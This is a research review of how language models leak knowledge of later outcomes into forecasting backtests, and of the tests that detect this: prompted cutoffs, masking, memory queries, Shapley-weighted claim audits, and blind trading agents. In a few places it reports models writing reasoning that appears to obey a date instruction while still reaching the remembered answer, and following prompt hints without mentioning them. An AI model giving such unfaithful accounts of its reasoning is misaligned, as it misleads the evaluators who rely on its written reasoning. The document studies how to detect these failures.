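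## Can a model be told to ignore what happened later?

Models cannot reliably ignore what happened later when told to. An instruction to use only knowledge from before a given date, called a prompted cutoff, often reduces leakage, but models still tend to do better than they should on events covered by their training. Reading a model's written reasoning can expose a leak but cannot rule one out.

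### Why evaluators want it to work

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical prompted cutoff: "Assume you are an AI with a knowledge cutoff of December 31, 2020." If such a prompt worked, evaluators could backtest today's best models on decades of events without building dated models or waiting for new outcomes. They could also use it through commercial services that give no access to a model's parameters.

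The instruction changes the model's input but not its parameters, so the method works only if the model can imitate a version of itself trained only on data up to the as-of date. It must leave out what it learned later and also work out what that version would have predicted. On the GDP question, a model that ignores the official figure still has to produce a forecast close to the professionals' 43.5%.

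### GPT-4o and the year 2010

Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked it for US GDP growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 2.5%, a threshold that about half of past quarters exceeded. GPT-4o was right 97.6% of the time up to 2010 and 98.0% of the time afterward. Nobody in 2010 could have forecast the next 13 years that well. In a similar test without the instruction, GPT-4o was right 40% of the time on quarters after its real cutoff, but there were at most six of them.

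The 98.0% comes from a version that put the instruction only in the system prompt. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues also put the instruction in the user's message, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and got 69% of the other 13 right. Placement clearly matters, but the refusals give no forecasts to assess, and the 13 answers are hard to interpret. They were too high by about 0.6 percentage points on average. A model could make that error by forecasting honestly and expecting a stronger recovery, or by recalling each figure and shifting it upward.

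In another test, GPT-4o was told to give the closing level of the S&P 500 share index using no information from after the previous day. Its average error was 0.81%, but this is weak evidence of recall because the index rarely moves much in a day. Even on dates after its real cutoff, GPT-4o's error was only 0.64% when the prompt supplied the previous two closing levels. The direction of the daily move is stronger evidence, because GPT-4o got it right on 69.6% of days before its real cutoff, despite the instruction, compared with 42.2% after it.

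### Simulated and true ignorance

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of prompted cutoffs on forecasting questions. Nine models were given 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest training cutoff among the models (April 2024), so every model could have learned the outcomes. The other 276 resolved after the latest training cutoff (January 2025), so none of the models could have learned them.

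Li and colleagues instructed the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, which was before any of the questions resolved. They call the result simulated ignorance on the earlier questions and true ignorance on the later ones. If the instruction worked, they argue, the Brier scores on the two groups should match. They ran each model three times on each question and averaged the forecasts, with and without the instruction, and with and without a request to reason step by step.

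The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

The remaining gap averaged 0.086 for three models that Li and colleagues class as reasoning models, meaning that developers trained them by reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing. It averaged 0.064 for the other six. Together these figures imply an average gap of about 0.07 with the instruction and about 0.14 without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not narrow the gap, which was then 0.097 for the reasoning models and 0.067 for the others.

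Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches models to write reasoning that complies with the instruction but still leads to the remembered answer. Their comparison of reasoning and "non-reasoning" models can't establish this, because the three reasoning models include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are among the most capable in the test and may remember more. The "non-reasoning" group also includes two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to reason.

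The finding about written reasoning is better supported. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the step-by-step answers to the earlier questions for any mention of information from after January 1, 2023. It found none in 98.8% of the reasoning models' answers and 98.2% of the other models' answers. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36. The gap in scores remained even though almost all of the written reasoning appeared to contain no later information.

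One example is a question on whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 1, 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that past conflicts suggested a rough starting point of 10–20%, then answered 4%. There was no ceasefire, so knowledge of the outcome could explain the lower figure, but so could legitimate evidence from 2022 that neither side was close to a deal.

### Does the gap measure leakage?

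A performance gap between earlier and later questions can also come from recency or from harder questions, so it does not by itself show that the models failed to follow the instruction. The earlier questions resolved within about 15 months of the fixed date of January 1, 2023, and the later ones more than two years after it. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly would therefore know less that was relevant to the later questions and would probably do worse on them.

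Li and colleagues used the Metaculus community's forecasts from the first two weeks after each question opened to check whether the earlier and later questions were equally hard. The community scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, which suggests that the two groups were about equally hard for people with up-to-date information. It doesn't show that they would be equally hard for someone whose information stopped in January 2023, which is how the models were told to answer.

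Comparing two models on the same questions removes most of this problem. Questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024 did so after GPT-5.1's cutoff of September 2024 but mostly before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff. Li and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another.

| Brier score | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions resolving in late 2024 | 0.204 | 0.136 |
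| Questions resolving after both cutoffs | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Both models answered the same questions in each row, so difficulty can't explain DeepSeek's lead in late 2024. Greater general ability can't explain it either, because DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 once neither model could know the outcomes. Each model's score also worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek.

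However, DeepSeek's later cutoff meant that it trained on news from the autumn of 2024 as well as on outcomes. That news would have improved its forecasts even on questions whose answers it had never seen. Li and colleagues argue that the comparison rules this out because both models were given the questions at the same distance from resolution, but DeepSeek's training still ended later.

The instruction was to ignore everything after January 1, 2023, so using news from October 2024 violates it just as using the outcome does. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the instruction failed to prevent the use of later information, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek recalled the answers. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and Li and colleagues don't report the number of questions or a margin of error.

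### Which knowledge is easier to set aside

Prompted cutoffs work better when a question is directly about the fact the model was told to ignore. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three kinds of knowledge on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and counted the instruction as successful when it moved the answer towards the older one.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Success rate |
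|---|---|---|
| Facts | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| Word meanings | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0% |
| Consequences of later events | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

The correct answer to the last question is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games. The model has to ignore the pandemic even though the question doesn't mention it. Forecasting is most like this case, because an outcome usually depends on many events that the question leaves out.

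Reasoning models did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%. Li and colleagues found larger gaps for reasoning models, but they measured something different. The Olympics question offers two answers, and a model can choose 2020 by inferring that the pandemic is still to come, without forgetting anything. A Brier score also registers small shifts in probability that a choice between two options can miss.

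Better wording helps too. Asai and colleagues had models first restate their cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. On questions about consequences, GPT-4o's rate of choosing the historically correct answer rose from 50.5% to 66.4%. Adding "Let's think step by step" instead lowered the rate to 25.1%, possibly because the model brought up later events while reasoning. Even the best combination of model and prompt failed on more than a quarter of these questions.

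Asai and colleagues also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with cutoffs set from nine years before the event to the year of the event. The model correctly answered "no" 72% of the time on average with the basic instruction and 89.5% with the improved prompt. These rates may overstate how well the prompts worked, because "no" was the right answer under every cutoff, so a model that denied everything would have scored 100%.

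Telling a model to ignore later events can stop it from giving the answer it remembers without making it forecast like an analyst of the time. In *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), models had to predict the share prices of seven large technology companies a year ahead. Liu and colleagues counted a prediction as a leak if it was within 3% of the real price and they had already confirmed that the model could recall that price. An explicit instruction reduced GPT-4o's leakage from 86.6% to 7.2%, but the average distance between its predictions and those of human analysts grew almost sevenfold. Gemini 1.5 Pro's leakage fell from 36.2% to 5.9% with little change in that distance, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still leaked 43.9% of the time.

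On some tasks, no prompt prevented leakage. When Liu and colleagues asked for notable research papers published before a given date, at least 38% of the results counted as leaks whatever the model or prompt. With GPT-4o, the explicit instruction raised the share of leaks slightly, from 82% to 86%.

Leakage also rose as the artificial cutoff moved closer to the event. When GPT-4o was asked for the date of an unpredictable event, such as a shipwreck, it leaked the date 38.0% of the time with a cutoff one week before the event and 3.5% of the time with a cutoff one year before. The basic instruction in Asai and colleagues' test also worked least well with the nearest cutoff. This is a problem for backtests, which often ask for forecasts only weeks or months ahead.

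Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may follow date instructions better. Developers could also improve compliance by amplifying particular features of a model's activations, as Merchant and Levy (2026) did in *Forecasting With LLMs*. In either case, an evaluator would still need evidence that the forecast came from permitted information.

### Auditing the reasoning claim by claim

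The model's written reasoning is an obvious place to look for that evidence. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) developed an audit that does more than search for forbidden dates. A language model splits the reasoning into single-fact claims, and the audit then establishes when each claim first became public. It treats definitions as safe and any statement of the outcome as leaked. For most other claims, a second model judges whether the stated date is plausible, and the audit checks doubtful cases with a web search.

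The search matters because models can misdate events. One question, with an as-of date of September 1, 2018, was whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla. Qwen3.5-35B cited a settlement with the US securities regulator and dated it to late August. The settlement came on September 29, so a reviewer who trusted the model's dates would not have flagged the claims about it as leakage.

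The audit then weights each claim by how much it affected the forecast, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The model forecasts repeatedly from different subsets of the claims. Let $v(S)$ be the score, relative to a baseline, when it sees only the claims in subset $S$. The full set $N$ contains $n$ claims, which could arrive in $n!$ different orders. For each order $\pi$, let $B_{\pi}$ be the claims that arrive before claim $i$. The Shapley value of claim $i$ is the average amount it adds over all these orders:

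$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[v(B_{\pi} \text{ with } i) - v(B_{\pi})\big].$$

Suppose a model's reasoning on the GDP question contains two claims. Claim A, that households still had savings from the pandemic, was public by December 2022. Claim B, that consumer spending grew strongly in the third quarter of 2023, became public only later. The scores below are invented.

| Claims shown | Score $v$ |
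|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A only | 0.10 |
| B only | 0.30 |
| A and B | 0.36 |

Claim A adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.06 if it follows B, so its Shapley value is 0.08. Claim B adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.26 if it follows A, so its value is 0.28. The two values sum to 0.36, the full effect of the reasoning.

The audit reports the share of the total weight that belongs to leaked claims:

$$\text{leaked share} = \frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|},$$

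where $\ell_i$ is 1 for a leaked claim and 0 for any other. Here it is $0.28/0.36$, or 78%, although only half of the claims leaked. In the Tesla case it was 46%. Twenty claims would have more than a million subsets, so for longer reasoning the audit estimates the values from a sample.

### What the audit found

Zhang and colleagues applied the audit to 1,942 questions that resolved before the cutoffs of all three models tested and 827 that resolved after. Each cell of the table shows the leaked share for the earlier questions, then for the later ones.

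| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 5.2% / 0.6% | 2.7% / 0.5% | 1.0% / 0.2% |
| Instruction and date-filtered search | 13.1% / 16.7% | 8.9% / 17.0% | 4.7% / 18.5% |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% / 3.7% | 1.0% / 2.7% | 0.8% / 4.2% |

In the first row, the models could not have known the later outcomes and the leaked share was close to zero, which suggests that the audit raises few false alarms. The leaked share was several times higher on the earlier questions, but part of that difference could come from the choice of questions, because the two groups came from different collections.

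In the second row, the 16.7% to 18.5% on the later questions must have come almost entirely from search results rather than training. Those pages passed the search engine's date filter, for example because their owners had updated them.

TimeSPEC is Zhang and colleagues' system for preventing such leaks. It drafts a forecast using date-filtered search, dates every claim and discards the leaked ones. If it finds any, it searches again and audits the new draft. Finally, it prompts the model to forecast using only the question and the remaining claims. Compared with unaudited search, TimeSPEC cut the leaked share by 83% to 89% on the earlier questions and by 77% to 84% on the later ones. Brier scores on the earlier questions worsened by at most 0.015.

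Removing leaked claims lowered scores more where the past offered less guidance. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen to predict how shares would rank by return over the six months from December 1, 2019, just before the pandemic. On a scale where random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking 1, Qwen scored 0.704 with only a date instruction and 0.602 after a simpler version of the audit, without web search, removed leaked claims. On US Supreme Court cases, the same step barely changed the score, from 0.815 to 0.813. This fits the idea that the model relied on memory for the pandemic-era returns but hardly needed it for the court cases.

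TimeSPEC scored 0.613 on the share rankings, but 12.2% of the weight still rested on leaked claims, and the model making the final forecast still had its memory of 2020. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe it as what an honest analyst could have produced before the pandemic.

### Memory that never becomes a claim

A claim-level audit checks only what the model writes down. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TimeSPEC blocks leaked information without removing it from the model. Telling the model to use only the approved claims is also a prompted instruction, so it has the same weaknesses as other prompted instructions.

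The Shapley weights don't detect memory that the model uses without writing it down, either. The model has the same parameters in every run, including the one with no claims, so if it has memorized that the economy grew in late 2023, it may give a good forecast in that run too. The values divide up only the improvement from adding claims, $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so the memorized outcome gets no weight. Claude's leaked share of 1.0% on the earlier questions could mean that it followed the date instruction, or that it used its memory without mentioning it.

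Hindsight can also affect which legitimate facts a model includes. On the GDP question, a model trained on data that includes the answer could cite strong hiring in 2022 and leave out the professionals' gloomy forecasts. Every claim would have a valid date, so the leaked share measured in the audit would be zero.

Recent research gives little reason to assume that models write down everything that influences them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models often followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, or kept "reasoning" long after settling on an answer, though written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) studied counting tasks and found that in 434 of 697 incorrect responses, the answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning.

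A model can recall an outcome without writing out any steps, so a backtest is a poor setting in which to expect its written reasoning to show faithfully how it reached a forecast. An evaluator can reject a forecast if an audit finds a leaked claim that moved it. An audit that finds no such claim shows only that the stated argument used permitted information. Knowledge of the outcome may still have affected the model's probability.

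## What do tests that hide or isolate names and dates show?

Models can often work out which company a text is about even when names and dates are hidden, and tests that supply only a name and a date show that models have memorised many past outcomes. Neither kind of test can show on its own whether a forecast relied on that memory, so the most informative studies combine the two.

Masking removes the names and dates that could prompt recall but keeps the evidence, so any remaining skill should come from reasoning. A memory query gives the model the name and date without the evidence, so accurate answers should come from recall.

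### How masking works

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, masked company names in news headlines. They took each company's official name, stripped endings such as "Inc", and searched the headline for close matches, because journalists often shorten names. They also looked up related terms, so that masking a headline about Apple would remove those terms as well as the word "Apple".

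Longer texts contain many other clues. In 2025, Engelberg, Manela and colleagues proposed "entity neutering", in which a language model removes the identifying details and rewrites the rest of the text. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) describes a variant that replaces names with other names instead of blanks. The result reads naturally, but the new name could lead the model being tested to use training data about the wrong company.

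Lopez-Lira and colleagues set two conditions for valid masking. The real model and an otherwise identical one with an earlier training cutoff must give the same answer to the masked text, and the real model must still do better than a simple baseline. If it doesn't beat the baseline, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks skill or the masking removed the evidence it needed.

### When masking helps

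Glasserman and Lin found that, within the model's training period, forecasts from anonymised headlines outperformed those from the originals. If the model had relied mainly on memory, anonymising the headlines should have made its forecasts worse. The usual interpretation is a distraction effect, in which general knowledge about a company interferes with the reading of the news. For example, a model that associates Apple with success might read a disappointing headline about it too favourably.

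According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, Engelberg and colleagues found that neutered text had similar sentiment to the original and predicted returns about as well.

Neither result shows that leakage was absent, because masking changes several things at once:

$$\text{named score} - \text{masked score} = \text{recall} + \text{useful company knowledge} - \text{distraction}.$$

If recall adds 5 points, useful knowledge adds nothing and distraction subtracts 7, the masked forecasts will score 2 points higher even though the named ones benefit from leakage.

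Masking can hide information that a model needs to interpret a text. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a firm that says it will lay off 10,000 employees. This would be drastic at a company with 20,000 staff and minor at one with a million, but a masked text may not show the firm's size. According to *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), Wu and colleagues found that masking earnings calls usually did more harm by removing information than good by reducing bias. A drop in the score after masking is therefore not a measure of leakage either.

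### Identifying Ethan Allen

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested whether entity neutering hides a company's identity. They masked the names, numbers, places and dates in chief executives' opening statements on earnings calls, then asked GPT-4o to identify the company. One statement mentioned retail backlogs, design centers, a large contract order and a change in the tax laws. GPT-4o correctly identified the company as the furniture company Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018.

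The table shows how often GPT-4o identified masked calls by seven large technology companies, all from before its training cutoff.

| Company | Company correct | Year correct | Quarter and year correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100% | 96% | 93% |
| Meta | 100% | 73% | 2% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 62% | 1% |
| Nvidia | 94% | 50% | 2% |
| Alphabet | 92% | 59% | 7% |
| Tesla | 86% | 39% | 4% |
| Amazon | 85% | 31% | 4% |

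The very low figures in the last column probably come from mismatched quarter labels. Meta reports its fourth-quarter results on a call in the first quarter of the next year. If GPT-4o named the quarter being reported and the answer key used the date of the call, or the reverse, every answer would be wrong. Apple's fiscal first quarter ends in December, so the two labels agree for Apple. GPT-4o may therefore have dated the other companies' calls much better than the table suggests.

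Smaller companies were harder to identify. GPT-4o named the right company for 66% of calls by large firms, 41% of those by medium-sized firms and 31% of those by small firms.

Masking works better on short texts. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o one masked headline at a time, it identified companies in the largest size group 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing. When they gave it at least ten masked headlines about one company from the same month, it identified the seven technology companies 70% of the time. Headlines that are well masked individually can therefore still reveal the company when an evaluator puts them in the same prompt.

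Removing only the dates is even less effective. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o each day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*, about nine at a time, without the date. For days before its cutoff, GPT-4o named the right month and year 90% of the time and the exact day 47% of the time. For later days, these figures fell to 21% and 8%.

### Recognising a company is not recalling an outcome

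A model can identify a company from masked text without remembering the events described. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o masked headlines grouped by month, it identified the company 21% of the time for headlines from before its training cutoff and 29% of the time for later ones. The later sample has only 133 cases, but GPT-4o cannot have seen those headlines in training, so it must have relied on general knowledge of what each company does. Lopez-Lira and colleagues treat a successful identification as proof that masking has failed, but it proves only that the text still points to the company.

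An analyst at the time would have had much of that knowledge too. Identification therefore shows that the model could draw on any memory it has of what happened next. An evaluator needs another test to find out whether the model has such a memory and whether it used that memory in the forecast.

A model's failure to identify the company is even weaker evidence against leakage. Suppose a masked article describes an airline cutting flights during a sudden health scare. The model may not know which airline it is but still recognise early 2020 and remember that airline shares collapsed, which is enough to improve its forecast.

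The identification test can also miss partial recognition. If a model puts a probability of 30% on the right company and 35% on a competitor, it names the competitor and the evaluator records a failure. That partial recognition could still improve the forecast. For these reasons, an evaluator can't rid a backtest of leakage by keeping only the texts that the model failed to identify. Lopez-Lira and colleagues say that the evaluator must also argue that the model has no route to the later information, which is hard to do for a page of ordinary prose.

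### Asking for the outcome alone

A memory query avoids these problems by leaving out the text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues used such queries to ask GPT-4o for past values of GDP growth and many other economic and financial series. The table shows the average error for dates before the model's cutoff (January 1990 to September 2023) and after it (October 2023 to February 2025).

| Series | Error before cutoff | Error after cutoff |
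|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Dow Jones, daily close | 0.53% | 13.01% |
| Nasdaq Composite, daily close | 1.80% | 20.48% |
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |

GPT-4o's answers for dates before the cutoff show recall beyond reasonable doubt. The S&P 500 levels it gave were off by an average of 0.61% across 8,488 trading days, an accuracy nobody could reach by guessing. They also moved in the right direction from the previous day 81% of the time, compared with 46% after the cutoff.

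However, models remember some outcomes better than others. GPT-4o's figures for monthly US job growth were off by an average of 66% over the whole period before its cutoff, but by almost nothing over the last ten years of that period. For month-end share prices between 2014 and September 2023, its average error was 3% for the largest companies and 15% for the smallest. A backtest on small companies may therefore contain less leakage than one on the S&P 500, and an evaluator should run the memory query on the outcomes being forecast.

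Asking for a fact without context can also understate what the model has memorised. When asked for Apple's share price at the end of months before its training cutoff, GPT-4o got the direction of the monthly change right 73% of the time, and 84% when the prompt included the two previous month-end prices. For months after the cutoff, accuracy with the two previous prices was 56%, though this is based on only ten answers. The extra prices seem to have helped the model recall the answer, and real forecasting prompts usually include such figures.

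### Does the forecast use the memory?

A perfect answer to a memory query doesn't show that the model used that information when it made a forecast from a headline. Gao and colleagues designed a statistical test of whether it did, which compares forecasts on cases the model remembers well with forecasts on cases it does not.

They start with the memory query from the Kodak example and record the probabilities of the answers "up", "down" and "unknown". They call the total probability of the two directions Lookahead Propensity, or LAP:

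$$\text{LAP} = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down}).$$

For Kodak on July 29, 2020, LAP was almost exactly 1. A LAP near 0 means the model did not commit to a direction. LAP does not measure whether the direction is right, so Gao and colleagues checked this separately. The difference $P(\text{up}) - P(\text{down})$ predicted the actual share return only in the half of cases with higher LAP.

The main test is a regression of the outcome $Y$ on the model's forecast $F$, which comes from the headline or transcript:

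$$Y = \varphi F + \eta\,\text{LAP} + \delta\,(F \times \text{LAP}) + \text{other terms}.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the strength of the relationship between forecast and outcome when LAP is 0. The interaction term $\delta$ is how much that strength increases as LAP rises from 0 to 1. If forecasts rely on memory, they should track outcomes more closely where the memory is stronger, so $\delta$ should be positive.

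Gao and colleagues applied the test to Llama-3.3-70B on two tasks. In one, the model judged whether a headline was good, bad or neutral for the next day's share price. In the other, it read part of an earnings call and forecast capital spending two quarters ahead.

| | Headlines | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before the cutoff | 91,357 | 106,994 |
| Effect of the forecast, ignoring LAP | 0.209 | 0.547 |
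| Interaction $\delta$ | 0.162 | 0.512 |
| t-statistic of $\delta$ | 3.64 | 2.01 |
| Increase in effect per standard deviation of LAP | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| The same, as a share of the effect ignoring LAP | 32% | 12% |
| t-statistic of $\delta$ after the cutoff | 1.06 | 1.35 |

For headlines, a one-step improvement in the forecast, such as from neutral to good, went with a next-day return 0.141 percentage points higher when LAP was 0 and 0.303 points higher when it was 1. The capital spending result is much less certain, because LAP averaged only 0.028 and the t-statistic of 2.01 barely passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

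The 32% measures how much stronger the forecasts became with a typical increase in LAP, not the share of the model's apparent skill that came from leakage. The model also forecast well when it could not have remembered the outcome. In 2024, after its stated cutoff, a one-step improvement was associated with a return 0.436 points higher, about twice the earlier figure.

### When the test misses leakage

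The regression can miss leakage if the model has memorised every case about equally well, because LAP then hardly varies. It can also miss leakage if the headline prompts recall that the name and date alone do not.

A less obvious failure occurs when the leakage is severe. Gao and colleagues model the forecast as the part of the outcome that was predictable at the time, plus a share $k$ of the surprise. Let $V_p$ be the variance of the predictable part and $V_s$ the variance of the surprise. A regression of outcomes on forecasts then has the slope

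$$\frac{V_p + k V_s}{V_p + k^2 V_s}.$$

Suppose the surprise has four times the variance of the predictable part. The slope is 1 for an honest forecast ($k = 0$), 1.6 for $k = 0.25$, 1.5 for $k = 0.5$, and 1 again for $k = 1$, where the forecast repeats the outcome exactly. $\delta$ will be zero if, in each case, the model either remembers the outcome perfectly and repeats it or does not remember it at all.

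Gao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the model never passes on its memory perfectly and that the slope does not fall as LAP rises. The second assumption is hard to meet for share prices, which consist almost entirely of surprise. If the surprise had 100 times the variance of the predictable part, the slope would peak at $k = 0.09$ and then fall. Evaluators can check this assumption by estimating the slope separately for cases with low, medium and high LAP.

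### When the test raises a false alarm

The test can also indicate leakage where there is none, because the press writes most about dramatic days. Suppose a model that doesn't recall the outcomes picks the right direction 55% of the time. If shares move by 1% on quiet days and 4% on dramatic ones, following its forecasts earns an average of 0.1% on quiet days and 0.4% on dramatic ones. The model is no more accurate on dramatic days, but if its LAP is higher on those days, $\delta$ will be positive.

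This is a realistic concern, since average LAP for headlines peaked at 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic made share prices unusually volatile. Adding an interaction between the forecast and each share's recent volatility would help separate the two explanations. Gao and colleagues added an interaction between the forecast and the model's confidence in its reading of the headline. This left $\delta$ almost unchanged, but it does not directly control for volatility.

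Their main defence is a test on events after the cutoff, where they found no significant interaction. They argue that if LAP only reflected how prominent a company or day was, the interaction should persist at least partly on these later events, so they interpret the result as support for leakage.

That support is weak because LAP for headlines barely varied after the cutoff, with a standard deviation of about six millionths, which made any interaction hard to detect. Multiplying the estimated $\delta$ by that standard deviation gives an increase of about 0.058 percentage points, close to the 0.067 before the cutoff. For capital spending, the same calculation gives 0.091, which is larger than the earlier 0.065. The estimates after the cutoff are too imprecise to rule out an interaction as strong as the earlier one.

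Another result suggests that LAP may reflect more than memory. The direction of the model's supposed recall still predicted the outcome for capital spending after the cutoff (t-statistic 2.98), when the model should have had no outcomes to recall. Its tiny leanings towards "up" or "down" may instead reflect general knowledge of which companies invest heavily, and this version of the regression only partly controls for that.

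A positive $\delta$ is therefore good reason to distrust a backtest, especially if it stays positive after controlling for volatility and company size. However, a $\delta$ of zero doesn't rule out leakage.

### Named and blind agents on both sides of the cutoff

Masking gives a clearer answer when an evaluator repeats it on events after the cutoff. Distraction and useful company knowledge should affect the named forecasts in both periods, but recall can help only in the earlier one. The estimate of leakage is the change in the gap:

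$$(\text{named} - \text{masked})_{\text{before}} - (\text{named} - \text{masked})_{\text{after}}.$$

This requires a weaker assumption than simply comparing scores before and after the cutoff. One period may be harder than the other, as long as the extra difficulty affects named and masked forecasts equally.

Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, applied this design to trading agents, systems in which a language model reads information and decides whether to trade. The agents traded 56 large US stocks in 2020, 2022 and 2026. In one task, they took positions before 598 earnings announcements. In the other, they decided what to do after 409 price drops of at least 3% that followed bad news.

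Every agent made each decision twice, once with the stock's name and the dates shown and once "blind". For the blind earnings decisions, Wang replaced company names with aliases, masked people, products and dates, and rescaled share prices to start at 100. A scan of 4,830 blind prompts found no remaining ticker, company name, year or date, but a model might still recognise a famous crash from the pattern of prices.

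Wang also ran a memory query that gave GPT-5.6 Luna only the stock's ticker, its sector and the dates of the announcement. The model correctly predicted the direction of the share price for 59.2% of the announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. The drop of 5.9 points could easily be chance, because only 137 announcements came after the cutoff. It is better evidence that the model took a position on 173 of the 461 earlier announcements and on none of the later ones.

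Over both periods, the memory query was right 57.9% of the time. No agent that read headlines, prices and other evidence did better than 54.5%.

GPT-5.6 Luna's agents did not necessarily use this memory. The table shows how much more each model's multi-step agent earned with names than without them. Earnings figures are in basis points per announcement, adjusted for general market movements, and price-drop figures are in percentage points over 20 trading days.

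| Model | Earnings, before cutoff | Earnings, after cutoff | Drops, before cutoff | Drops, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.18 | +1.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +30.3 | −22.0 | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +3.1 | −2.7 | +0.66 | +2.43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +5.8 | +5.7 | +1.70 | −4.17 |

Only the Gemini agent shows a clear sign of leakage, and only before earnings announcements. When it could see names, it earned 32.6 basis points per announcement before its cutoff and lost 25.5 after it. With names hidden, it earned 1.4 basis points before the cutoff.

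The fall from +32.6 to −25.5 basis points overstates the role of memory, because the market changed too. Buying before every announcement earned 71.2 basis points in 2020 and lost 32.6 in 2026, and the Gemini agent mostly bought. Comparing its results with the blind runs removes much of this effect. The gap fell by about 52 basis points, from 30.3 before the cutoff (95% interval 16.5 to 46.2) to −22.0 after it.

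How much of that change is leakage depends on why names hurt after the cutoff. If names distract the agent in every period, recall added more than the 30.3-point gap, because it also offset the distraction. If the −22.0 is partly chance, which its interval of −44.9 to +0.2 allows, recall added less than 52 points. Wang ran each model only once, and a simpler Gemini agent that decided in a single step did better with names both before and after the cutoff. One strong result among several agents is good evidence that leakage can be large, but not that it is usually large.

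In the price-drop test, names improved the choices in most comparisons. A researcher who tested only on old events might have attributed this to memory. But the advantage did not generally shrink after the cutoff, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was largest in that period. An agent that sees the name knows what kind of company has fallen, as an investor at the time would have.

Memory may have played a larger part in the agents' warnings that a share would fall further. In 2020, the multi-step Gemini agent's warnings had an AUC of 0.73 with company names and 0.57 without them. This gap is consistent with recall of the pandemic crash, but the names could also have helped the agent infer which businesses a lockdown would hurt.

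### Has the model seen this text before?

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest method that uses only output probabilities measures perplexity, which is usually lower for text the model was trained on. Another, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens, because a text that was not in the training data is likely to contain a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. A third compares the result with that of a second model, to allow for text that is easy for any model to predict.

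Even a perfect membership inference test on a headline would not show whether a model had trained on the outcome. A model may have trained on the headline announcing Kodak's loan, which was legitimate information and contained nothing about the next day's share price. The test would flag this harmless exposure as contamination. If the model had not trained on that headline but had trained on a later article reporting the 318% rise, the test would not detect the harmful leak.

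The available methods are also far from perfect. Roy and colleagues tested whether five such scores could identify which models had trained on text from a given date. They calculated the scores for seven open models on 42,800 short prompts about share prices between 2019 and 2024. The models had different cutoffs, so the same date could fall inside one model's training period and outside another's.

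The scores mostly reflected which model was being tested. Large modern models predict almost any text better than small old ones do, and they also tend to have later cutoffs. The AUC was 0.64 to 0.99, depending on the method, but when Roy and colleagues adjusted for each model's usual scores, it fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, which is no better than guessing.

One model, TinyLlama, still appeared to show real detection, with an AUC of 0.93 when Roy and colleagues tested it separately. That result probably came from gradual changes over the years, because the AUC fell to 0.38 when they used only prompts from within three months of the model's cutoff. Memory should be easiest to detect in that period, since prompts from just before and just after the cutoff differ in little else.

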